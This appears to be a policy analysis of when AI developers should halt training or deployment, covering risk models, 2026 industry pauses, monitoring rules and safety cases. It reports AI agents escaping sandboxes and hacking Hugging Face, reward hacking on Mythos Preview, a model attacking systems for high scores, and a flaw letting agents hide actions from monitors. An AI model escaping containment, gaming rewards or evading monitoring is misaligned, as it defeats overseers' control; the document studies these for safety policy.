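Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, reacted badly to the new version at first but came to prefer it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise but used the exit it allowed, which would have tempted the company to understate the extra risk. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone, which they consider the most honest option.

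They also point to what Anthropic lost. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a regulator's attention. A real pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and a report in which it calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release won't have the same effect. Other companies may now weaken their own promises and add nothing in return. And if the problem is that nobody can act alone, they argue, Anthropic should be pushing much harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more of this, and in June its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to block or deter deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

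### A model with two sides

Numbers, even invented ones, make the case for carrying on easier to judge. Suppose a careful developer and its rivals are racing to build a system that could cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if the careful developer gets there first and 15% if a rival does. Each side is equally likely to be first, so the total risk is the average of the two, 10%.

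If the careful developer halts for good, a rival will certainly be first, and the risk rises to 15%. The halt's effectiveness (e) in the break-even formula would then be negative, so no level of danger could justify halting. The halt reduces the total risk only if it also changes the rivals' behavior enough to bring their risk from 15% to below 10%. They may spend more time on safety once they have less competition, or they may decide to stop too.

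The fall required, here 5 points, equals the careful developer's chance of being first multiplied by the difference between the two risks. It varies a good deal with the assumptions:

| Situation | Careful developer's risk | Its chance of being first | Rivals' risk | Total risk if nobody halts | Fall in rivals' risk needed to justify a permanent halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 5% | 50% | 15% | 10% | 5 points |
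| Careful developer only slightly safer | 12% | 50% | 15% | 13.5% | 1.5 points |
| Careful developer far behind | 5% | 10% | 15% | 14% | 1 point |
| Careful developer far ahead | 5% | 80% | 15% | 7% | 8 points |

The safety gap matters most, and it is the number a developer is least able to judge fairly. If the careful developer's real risk is 12%, its halt makes the world only slightly less safe, and a modest change in the rivals' behaviour would make up for it. If there is no gap, its halt makes the world no less safe.

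A developer far ahead of its rivals seems to have the strongest reason not to halt permanently, but that reason doesn't apply to a temporary halt. With a six-month lead, it could spend three months cutting its own risk from 5% to 3% and still probably win. The total risk would fall from 7% to 5.4%. This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads.

The length of a halt matters for evenly matched developers too. If a two-week halt lowers the careful developer's chance of being first from 50% to 49%, the total risk rises by a tenth of a percentage point, which the developer can offset by using the two weeks to cut its own risk by a fifth of a point. If a year-long halt lowers that chance to 10%, the total risk would be 13.5%, well above the original 10%, even if the developer came back with a perfectly safe system. The argument against halting alone is therefore strong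 against a long halt and weak against a short one, such as a halt that begins automatically while people find out what a model has done. A developer can only guess how much ground it would lose in two weeks, but it can estimate that better than the chance of a catastrophe.

A halt by the leader may also slow its rivals, because they copy its work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones as well. Chinese companies would have worse algorithms and models to steal, and weaker American models to distil, which means training their own models on another model's answers. If rivals' progress depends on the careful developer's work, that developer loses less ground by halting than the table indicates. The delay reduces risk only if people use it to improve safeguards or pass laws. It could add to the danger if unused computing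 power builds up and allows a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards, an effect known as overhang.

Rivals also copy safeguards, and Anthropic's strategy relies on this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt safety techniques once somebody has published them, and take an interest in a responsible practice when recruits cite it as their reason for going elsewhere. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why. If a careful developer withdrew from the race, this influence would fade, and the rivals' risk might rise above 15%. Amodei admits that the influence works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into a safety race and a capabilities race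 at once, which is not worthwhile if the safety standard at the top is still far too low.

The simple model also assumes that only the first system matters. If the rivals finish theirs a few months later and it is as dangerous as before, the careful developer's 5% risk comes on top of their 15%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 19%, provided the two risks are independent. If the careful developer halts, the chance falls to 15%. Carrying on is safer only if the careful developer's presence brings the rivals' risk below about 10.5%. Anthropic's supporters therefore need a reason to think that a careful developer reduces the risk from other developers' systems, not only that its own system is less dangerous. It could reduce that risk by sharing safety research or by giving defenders a head start, as Project Glasswing tried to do.

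### Who gets to be the careful one?

Two developers can each estimate their own risk at 5% and the other's at 15%. Both will then carry on, although at most one can be right. If the true figure is 15% for both, either could have halted without making the world less safe, but neither would have known. People inside a company are badly placed to notice this kind of mistake. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, so many of its staff already thought well of it when they arrived, and the same is presumably true to some extent elsewhere.

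Outsiders could measure how much safer one developer is than another. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company with employee-like access, and it has since begun working with them. thezvi praises the commitment but reports that the companies are not giving evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Even full access to one company wouldn't show which of two is safer, because somebody would have to examine both by the same standard.

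### An argument with no stopping point

The comparison applies however high the risks are. If a developer puts its own risk at 50% and its rivals' at 60%, the overall risk is 55%, and a permanent halt would raise it to 60%. By the same logic, a company could carry on with a system it thought more likely than not to cause a catastrophe, as long as it thought its rivals' systems were more dangerous. Taken further, this logic might seem to justify attacking a rival's data centre.

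Anthropic's answer is partly procedural. It has to publish its reasoning and get its board's approval, and it promises to acknowledge when its models pose a serious risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers. Amodei also writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi points out that he doesn't explain why he believes this, or how he would find out if he was wrong.

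A fixed limit would answer the objection better. A developer could announce in advance a level of risk at which it will stop, whatever its rivals do. Under the model, such a limit might make things worse on the day it took effect. But it would give governments a clear warning and keep the developer from repeatedly justifying one more step. Anthropic's old promise was roughly this kind of limit, with an exit clause, but its present policy has no such limit.

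### Could a halt persuade others to stop?

This section has so far treated the risk from rivals as fixed. If a halt can persuade them or their governments to act, that may be most of its value. A company that gives up revenue and its competitive position is harder to dismiss than one that publishes an essay. Anthropic's market value was around $1.3 trillion at the end of November, so investors would certainly notice a long pause, and politicians probably would too.

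*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier GovAI paper, sets out how one developer's halt could lead to others. In its scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers hear about it and pause related work. They analyse the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. The paper considers four versions, the first of which is voluntary and depends on public pressure.

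Suppose a halt could lead the industry to agree on rules that bring the total risk down to 3%. If the careful developer halts for good and nobody follows, the risk is 15%, compared with 10% if it never halts. A permanent halt is then the better choice only if the chance of an agreement is above about 42%, and few people would put it that high. But the developer can also halt for a limited time and resume if nobody responds. Suppose this lowers its chance of being first from 50% to 45%, so the total risk is 10.5% if nobody responds. The temporary halt is then the better choice if the chance of an agreement is above about 7%. A developer that doubts it can persuade anyone should announce an end date for its halt and state what it wants from the others.

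Karnofsky's worry applies to a developer that halts over a danger it can't demonstrate. Others may conclude that it exaggerates and be less willing to listen next time. Anthropic's uncertain biology tests are an example of the problem. But some people who favour slowing down value a short pause mainly because they think it makes later ones easier.

### If every developer's system would be catastrophic

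The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, holds that a system far more intelligent than people would probably be catastrophic if built with present methods, whoever built it. On that view, it hardly matters which developer builds it first. If the risk is 95% with the careful developer and 99% with its rivals, and each side is equally likely to be first, the total risk is 97%. A permanent halt by the careful developer would raise it to 99%, while a halt by everybody could remove nearly all of the danger.

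Researchers at the institute have therefore drafted an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development, perhaps for decades. It would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. To enforce the limit, governments would find existing AI chips and place them under monitoring. Countries could introduce the agreement in stages, starting from present conditions. By this reasoning too, one company's halt would achieve little unless it helped to bring about such an agreement.

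Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. An agreement that also bound China would largely remove the first reason, though governments would still have to detect cheating. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and suspects that he wouldn't. The other two reasons depend on how likely a catastrophe is. People can reasonably disagree about whether the benefits justify a 5% risk, but not about whether they justify a 95% risk.

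People who can't settle that question can still favour slowing down. The AI Futures Project has proposed an international agreement, but it thinks regulation within the United States may be a good place to start because it would also buy time against China.

### The calls of 2026

In July 2026, workers at AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government for ways to slow AI development deliberately. The AI Daily Brief newsletter lists a Bloomberg report of more than 1,100 signatories and other reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The two companies were asking for limits on them both, which is what the two-developer model predicts for companies that don't want to stop alone.

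In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on the pace of development, and international coordination with China alongside continued export controls on chips. Anthropic adopted only the first of these unilaterally.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry had to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and supported this by pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was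 a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026).

Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies in which they agreed to police themselves. Amodei notes that it recommends industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. He also welcomed the White House's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither arrangement requires any company to slow down.

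Agreeing on more than that proved difficult. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had taken his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get all the leading developers to agree on one.

On 30 November both companies went further. Amodei asked for a federal law with five elements, including speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, he wants public agencies or licensed third parties to be able to block a model's training or release, and he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers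 agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that crossing each threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards. OpenAI argued that shared standards were essential to avoid putting more cautious developers at a competitive disadvantage, as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

Diario TI observes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI proposed to stop development. The main difference, in its view, is that Anthropic would settle the matter by law and OpenAI by agreement between developers. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

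### Did any halt change what a rival did?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training during the summer. Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September, in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that Anthropic was the second to disclose its pause. OpenAI had paused after its agents attacked another company. Anthropic attributed its own pause of several weeks to two incidents with its own models, so the order of the disclosures does not show that it was imitating OpenAI. At most, OpenAI's disclosure may have made it easier for Anthropic to disclose its pause.

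In September, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It later said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and complained that a developer slowing down alone can't know whether the others are doing the same. Anthropic had just called for a slower pace, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it kept releasing new models in the autumn, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Anthropic predicts this behaviour from rivals in its own policy. The releases don't prove that Anthropic gained from OpenAI's pause or took less care because of it.

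Anthropic's latest delay comes closest to a halt meant to set an example. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had put off the early training of its next model by about six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new advanced models. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. He said no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the lost time, so Anthropic will lose less than six weeks of progress.

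No rival appears to have delayed a model in response, although three days of press coverage is a short time to judge by. Altman and Brockman's statement was hardly a response either, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had presented its central idea on 22 November. The one clear case of a company following another in 2026 is OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators, so the Race to the Top has so far worked for a practice that requires little sacrifice compared with a halt.

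The year's events give equally little support to the fear that a developer that halts will lose its position. Anthropic paused some training in the summer and still went public on 19 November, reaching a market value of $2 trillion on the first day. Amodei calls the latest delays costly, but developers have evidently survived pauses of a few weeks. The two leading developers paused at about the same time, though, so neither fell far behind the other. Neither has halted alone for six months, which would be a very different test.

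As OpenAI's complaint suggests, a conditional halt would be more practical if developers could see how fast the others were moving. One of them could then halt, and resume if the rest failed to follow. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common yardstick. But Pachocki admits that the figure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as reasoning step by step. OpenAI also calculates it with internal code, so outsiders can't verify it.

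Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its postponed training is due to begin the same month, and Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by then. He has not made the decision depend on whether any competitor slows down.

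## Should training stop while a decision is stalled?

Training is the easiest thing for a developer to halt while its executives are still arguing, because nobody depends on a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic, for example, could move a training run from November to January without taking anything away from its customers.

During a training run, engineers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. After a halt, they can resume from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since then. They can also return to an earlier one. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview in February because the model had learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this, changed the tasks, and resumed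 training.

The main drawbacks of a halt are idle computers and lost time. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the computing, to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Assuming each chip costs $3 an hour, leaving 100,000 of them idle for two weeks costs about $100 million. A developer can avoid part of this cost by using the chips for other work. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was continuing smaller training runs and work on customer products while its largest runs were on hold.

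Halting training is also effective against a danger that arises during training. If a model is trying to break out of its training environment, stopping the run stops the attempt. So in the break-even formula, S is low and e is high. If halting training does 0.2 units of harm, a tenth of the figure used earlier for a halt, and prevents 80% of the feared harm, and H is still 1,000, the break-even probability is 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

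Continuing a run under suspicion also gains less progress than it seems to, because the developer may have to discard the work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something has gone wrong and engineers will have to return to today's checkpoint. If the run continues for ten days while executives argue, three days of work will be wasted on average, so a ten-day halt loses an average of seven days of progress.

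Continuing to train may even make the model more dangerous. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 sets of tasks in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems to get a high score. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment used a high concentration of bad tasks, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much damage a few more days of an ordinary faulty run would do.

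### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. In many of these tasks, the model acts as an agent, running code and using other software by itself. Developers run the tasks in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from other systems, but in 2026 models from both companies reached systems outside their test environments.

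| Developer | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What had to be in place first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Agents under test broke into another company, Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | The same incident, and signs that Astra might be a severe cyber risk | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New security requirements and evidence from smaller runs |
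| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Repairs, better monitoring and no live internet access |
| Anthropic, August | Models reached real outside systems during evaluations | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Software that blocks escape attempts, and manual review of some tasks |

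OpenAI's summer halt lasted longer than two weeks for some projects. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters right after the incident, wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, safer way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. On 18 August, a significant number of projects involving Astra were still waiting for engineers to move them to stricter environments.

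OpenAI slowed work on Astra before it knew how dangerous the model was. On 7 August it announced that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September, further tests had convinced the company that Astra did reach the Critical level. The delay was useful because OpenAI used the time to test the model.

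The new requirements still did not stop a model in training from getting onto the internet 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August. The improved monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A developer that resumes after repairing one weakness should therefore expect others and be able to halt again quickly.

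Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to escape from the repaired environments. The agents used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services to get out of sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and reported the software flaws to the maintainers. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the halt also helped organisations that have nothing to do with AI training. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to use.

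When training resumed, OpenAI kept it off the live internet, and models now practise on stored copies of web pages and in simulated online environments. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier doubted that full separation was worth the trouble for one company acting alone, because it would in effect mean moving research teams into the data centres. Using stored pages avoids some of that disruption. OpenAI might have made this change anyway, but a halt gives engineers time and a reason to attempt changes that otherwise seem too disruptive.

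Anthropic halted less, and by 31 August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, though some high-risk tasks were still waiting for human review or an updated version of the blocking software. In April, long before the incidents, it had also frozen all changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems and reinstated them only after staff had fixed them. A freeze like this keeps new faults out of a run without stopping it, which is useful when the suspected problem is in what the developer is adding to training, not in the model.

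Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the two companies that paused. They decided what counted as a pause and whether they had met their own conditions.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI now has a rule for stalled decisions. If its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Whoever wants to continue therefore has the burden of proof, as Cruise did after California suspended its driverless service.

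Fortune (2026) described this as an automatic pause, but according to OpenAI, people still have to trigger it. A tired or divided team could miss the deadline, and the activity would continue. In Anthropic's evaluations, software that detects an escape attempt automatically blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has built a similar system for reinforcement learning, adjusted so that models don't learn to evade it.

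Ending one task out of many thousands barely affects a training run, so a developer can let an alarm do this even if most alarms are false. Stopping the whole run over every alarm would be expensive, and staff would soon look for ways round the rule. A halt can therefore begin with the suspicious task. If nobody explains the alarm within a set time, the halt can extend to similar tasks and then to the whole run.

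OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring and found that an alert would have gone out about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that. Even if the teams had been given another half-hour to decide, a default halt would have come more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI built the monitoring after studying this incident, so the replay doesn't show how well it would detect something unfamiliar. The September breach is better evidence, since the system caught it live.

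People have also erred towards carrying on. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about training tasks as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### How big is the jump after a pause?

Overhang is the best-known argument against halting training. Chip factories keep producing during a pause, and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. When the pause ends, the developer can use all the new chips and methods at once, and the next model may be far stronger than any it has tested.

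Suppose available computing power grows fivefold each year, and better methods make it three times as productive each year. Effective computing power then grows 15-fold a year. Over a fraction t of a year, it grows by a factor of 15^t, which is about 3.9 for six months and about 1.1 for two weeks.

These figures assume that both kinds of growth continue at full speed during the pause, that nobody uses the new capacity in the meantime, and that the developer can put all of it into one run on the first day back. The two growth rates are close to what researchers estimated for the years up to 2024, and either may have changed since. The table shows how much this matters:

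| Length of the pause | Computing 3× and methods 2× a year | Computing 5× and methods 3× a year | Computing 10× and methods 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Six weeks | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Six months | 2.4 | 3.9 | 7.1 |

The growth rate hardly matters for a two-week pause, but over six months it determines whether the jump is moderate or very large. The figures measure training inputs, though, and a model trained with 3.9 times the inputs is not 3.9 times as capable.

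The extra computing power would become available with or without a pause. A developer that kept training would reach the same level after six months, but in smaller steps, and could test each model before building the next. Those steps are still large. If a developer starts a new largest run every six months, each run is 3.9 times the size of the last. A two-week halt raises that to 4.3, a negligible difference. A six-month halt raises it to 15, which would take the developer well beyond anything its earlier tests cover.

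The jump may be smaller than this because a halt slows growth. Researchers discover many of their methods by experimenting on large models, and investors may buy fewer chips if the chips can't be used for the most valuable work. If methods didn't improve for six months while computing power kept growing fivefold a year, the jump would be 2.2-fold instead of 3.9-fold.

Developers can also restart gradually. They could reach a run 15 times the size of the last in two steps of about 3.9 times each, with a round of tests in between. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards before restarting the largest one. But a developer that has been idle for six months will be under pressure to skip the intermediate step, and can do so unless it has already committed to taking it or a law requires it.

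The overhang argument therefore does little to justify refusing a short pause, though it is a good reason to plan how a long one would end. It would apply to a default halt only if the halt lasted for months because nobody could agree to end it.

### Other ways a halt can do harm

Some safety research, like testing, is impossible if nobody may run the newest model. OpenAI's most useful work during the September pause was research of this kind. *Securing our frontier model training environment* states that the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment, so it must have kept running at least some of them while internal use was otherwise on hold. In August, it had moved safety and alignment projects to the new secure environments before other work. A halt rule should name such exceptions in advance, because during a crisis a research team will be tempted to call whatever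 it is doing safety work.

A halted model can still be stolen from disk, and a thief could continue training it elsewhere, so anyone who suspects a break-in has to protect the storage as well. Since April, Anthropic has cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding its weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. A stored model is easier to guard than one in training because fewer people need access to it.

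A halt can also leave a model partly trained, and OpenAI notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. Such a model does no harm while it is stored unused, but it may be less trustworthy than the finished one would have been, and staff who have lost their newest tool may want to use it anyway.

A halt can also add risk, because a team that has lost two weeks may cut tests to meet the old release date. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that slowing down should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes her, adds that market pressure will help determine how long the companies take. Nobody has measured whether the 2026 pauses led to rushed work. The one relevant fact suggests they did not, since OpenAI resumed training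 on 1 October but still held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A developer can reduce the pressure to catch up by committing, when the halt begins, to delay the release by as long as the halt lasts.

Anthropic set a clear but flexible test for ending a halt. In the spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer. OpenAI's present ban on live internet access has no such test. It will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and the company hasn't explained what would count as better, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Criteria like Anthropic's prevent a hurried restart, but a halt could still last indefinitely if nobody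 works on meeting them. The halt therefore also needs a date, a few days ahead, on which a named person has to report what remains to be done.

### Use inside the company

Stopping training doesn't stop anyone from using the model. Staff may already be working with a checkpoint of the new model, which can do harm even after training stops. An unreleased model may also have fewer safeguards than the public version and more access to the company's systems.

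In July, OpenAI described a new model that could keep working towards a goal for a long time through repeated attempts. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. One case came up during an internal evaluation in which the model was trying to improve the training of a small language model. The model already had this tendency, so halting further training would not have changed that. OpenAI would have had to restrict what the model could do while staff were using it.

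OpenAI's later halts took account of this. After the Hugging Face incident, it first stopped certain uses of its models, then paused training for two weeks. From 7 August it also required monitoring whenever anyone at the company ran Astra with tools, not only during training and testing. In September it stopped training and internal use, and it restored both on 1 October.

The harm from halting internal use is harder to estimate. Staff would lose a tool they use every day, as customers would, but staff are fewer and work for the company imposing the halt. A halt may also weaken protection, because developers increasingly use models to monitor other models. OpenAI's monitoring starts with simple detectors, passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, and uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company expects models to do most of its security work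 soon. An order to switch off every frontier model in the company would then also switch off the models used for monitoring and security.

For this reason, the default for internal use should be narrower than the default for training. While a decision is stalled, staff would not be able to use the model in ways that let it run code or reach outside systems, but people investigating the problem could still use it in a closed environment with monitoring. Access could reasonably return in the order OpenAI followed after July, with a limited and secure path first and other uses one at a time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has since made the distinction formal by treating research, internal use and public release as separate stages and requiring a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Separate reviews should also make it easier to halt one stage without the others.

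### Making the next stretch of training depend on evidence

On 28 September, while its training was on hold, OpenAI proposed a different default in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) describes as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

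Under such a rule, a run doesn't continue without an accepted safety case, so if executives can't agree, training stops without anyone ordering a halt. The rule also removes the incentive to delay an awkward discussion, because the company makes no progress on the run while it waits.

OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and how to investigate incidents in which a model misbehaves. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of ability brings unforeseen behaviour. By 18 November, it had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes, but it has not shown how demanding they are.

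*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That suits a finished product better than a model in training. The model keeps changing, so an argument that was sound may not hold a few days later. A safety case for training would need to state when it stops applying, for instance after a certain amount of further computing or once the model has internet access. The run would then stop at that point unless somebody had renewed the case.

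A safety case also needs a reader who is willing to reject it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and top management can accept or reject the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. Everyone involved in the decision therefore shares responsibility for a company that loses money while training is stopped.

Outside reviewers have already found problems of the kind a safety case should reveal. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in its internal systems. They had found these in a pilot review earlier in the year, and one would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs,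 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

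## Should a deployed model be switched off while a decision is stalled?

Switching off a model in use, unlike pausing training, affects people who had no part in the decision. Some would hardly notice, while others could be in serious trouble within the hour, so no single default suits everyone.

The right default for a user depends on how long they can manage without the model before somebody comes to harm, and how long it takes to get a substitute working. An advertising agency can wait days for help with its slogans, so the developer can cut off its access at once. A pharmacy that uses a model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations might manage by hand for an hour. If its old checking software takes four hours to set up, the pharmacy needs that software running before it loses the model. If the software takes only ten minutes to start, the developer can cut off the pharmacy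 at once too.

For some jobs, no substitute would be ready in time or good enough, and an organisation should never have relied on a single model for them. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the example of nuclear weapons, where preparing a fallback for the launch decision could be riskier than limiting the model's role in it from the start.

The developer often can't tell what kind of user it is serving, because it sells to companies that build their own products on the model and may never learn who uses those products. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping customer records that separate individuals, businesses and safety-critical users, so that the developer can warn safety-critical users first. Customers have a reason to call themselves safety-critical if that keeps their access, so the developer can ask for evidence, such as the results of a day spent working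 without the model.

### Measures between full service and a full stop

Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, O'Brien and colleagues describe five groups of measures that developers can combine: limits on who may use a model, how much they may use it, what they may use it for and what it can do, and shutdown. The table adapts their list and adds return to an earlier version, fallback and phase-out.

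| Measure | Danger it stops | What keeps running | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new access | Exposure of more people, including attackers who haven't signed up yet | Everything existing customers do | Existing users or the model itself cause the danger |
| Limits on users | Misuse by people the developer can identify or hasn't vetted | Service for everyone else, or for vetted users only | Attackers open new accounts or take over approved ones |
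| Limits on quantity | Harm that needs volume, such as mass disinformation | Short, ordinary use | One answer is enough to do harm |
| Limits on functions | One dangerous ability, such as writing exploits | All other functions | The filter misses requests, or nobody knows which function is dangerous |
| Return to an earlier version | A fault that came with an update | Full service on the older version | The older version has the same fault |
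| Fallback | Dangerous requests reaching the stronger model | Answers, usually of lower quality | The substitute refuses too, or the customer hasn't set it up |
| Phase-out | A danger that grows slowly | Everything, until the end date | The danger strikes before the end date |
| Complete withdrawal | All harm through the developer's own service | Copies that others hold | Others can do the same harm, or users have no substitute |

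O'Brien and colleagues illustrate usage limits with a hypothetical company that raises the number of requests customers may send per hour, which lets agents built on its model work for much longer. Someone uses these agents to destabilise a small country's government, and others use them to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, spends several months identifying the attackers, and then lifts the limit again. The limit works because these attackers need thousands of requests, but it would do little against someone who needs a single recipe for a pathogen.

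A developer can apply some limits on a model's functions much faster than others. It can stop the model from browsing the web or running other software by changing a setting, and it can block certain kinds of answers with an existing filter. Retraining the model takes longer, and someone has to check that the repair hasn't caused new faults. O'Brien and colleagues add that the usual kind of retraining steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. Even a simple limit can break a customer's software. If the developer reduces how much text the model can read at once, for instance, any program that sends longer documents stops working.

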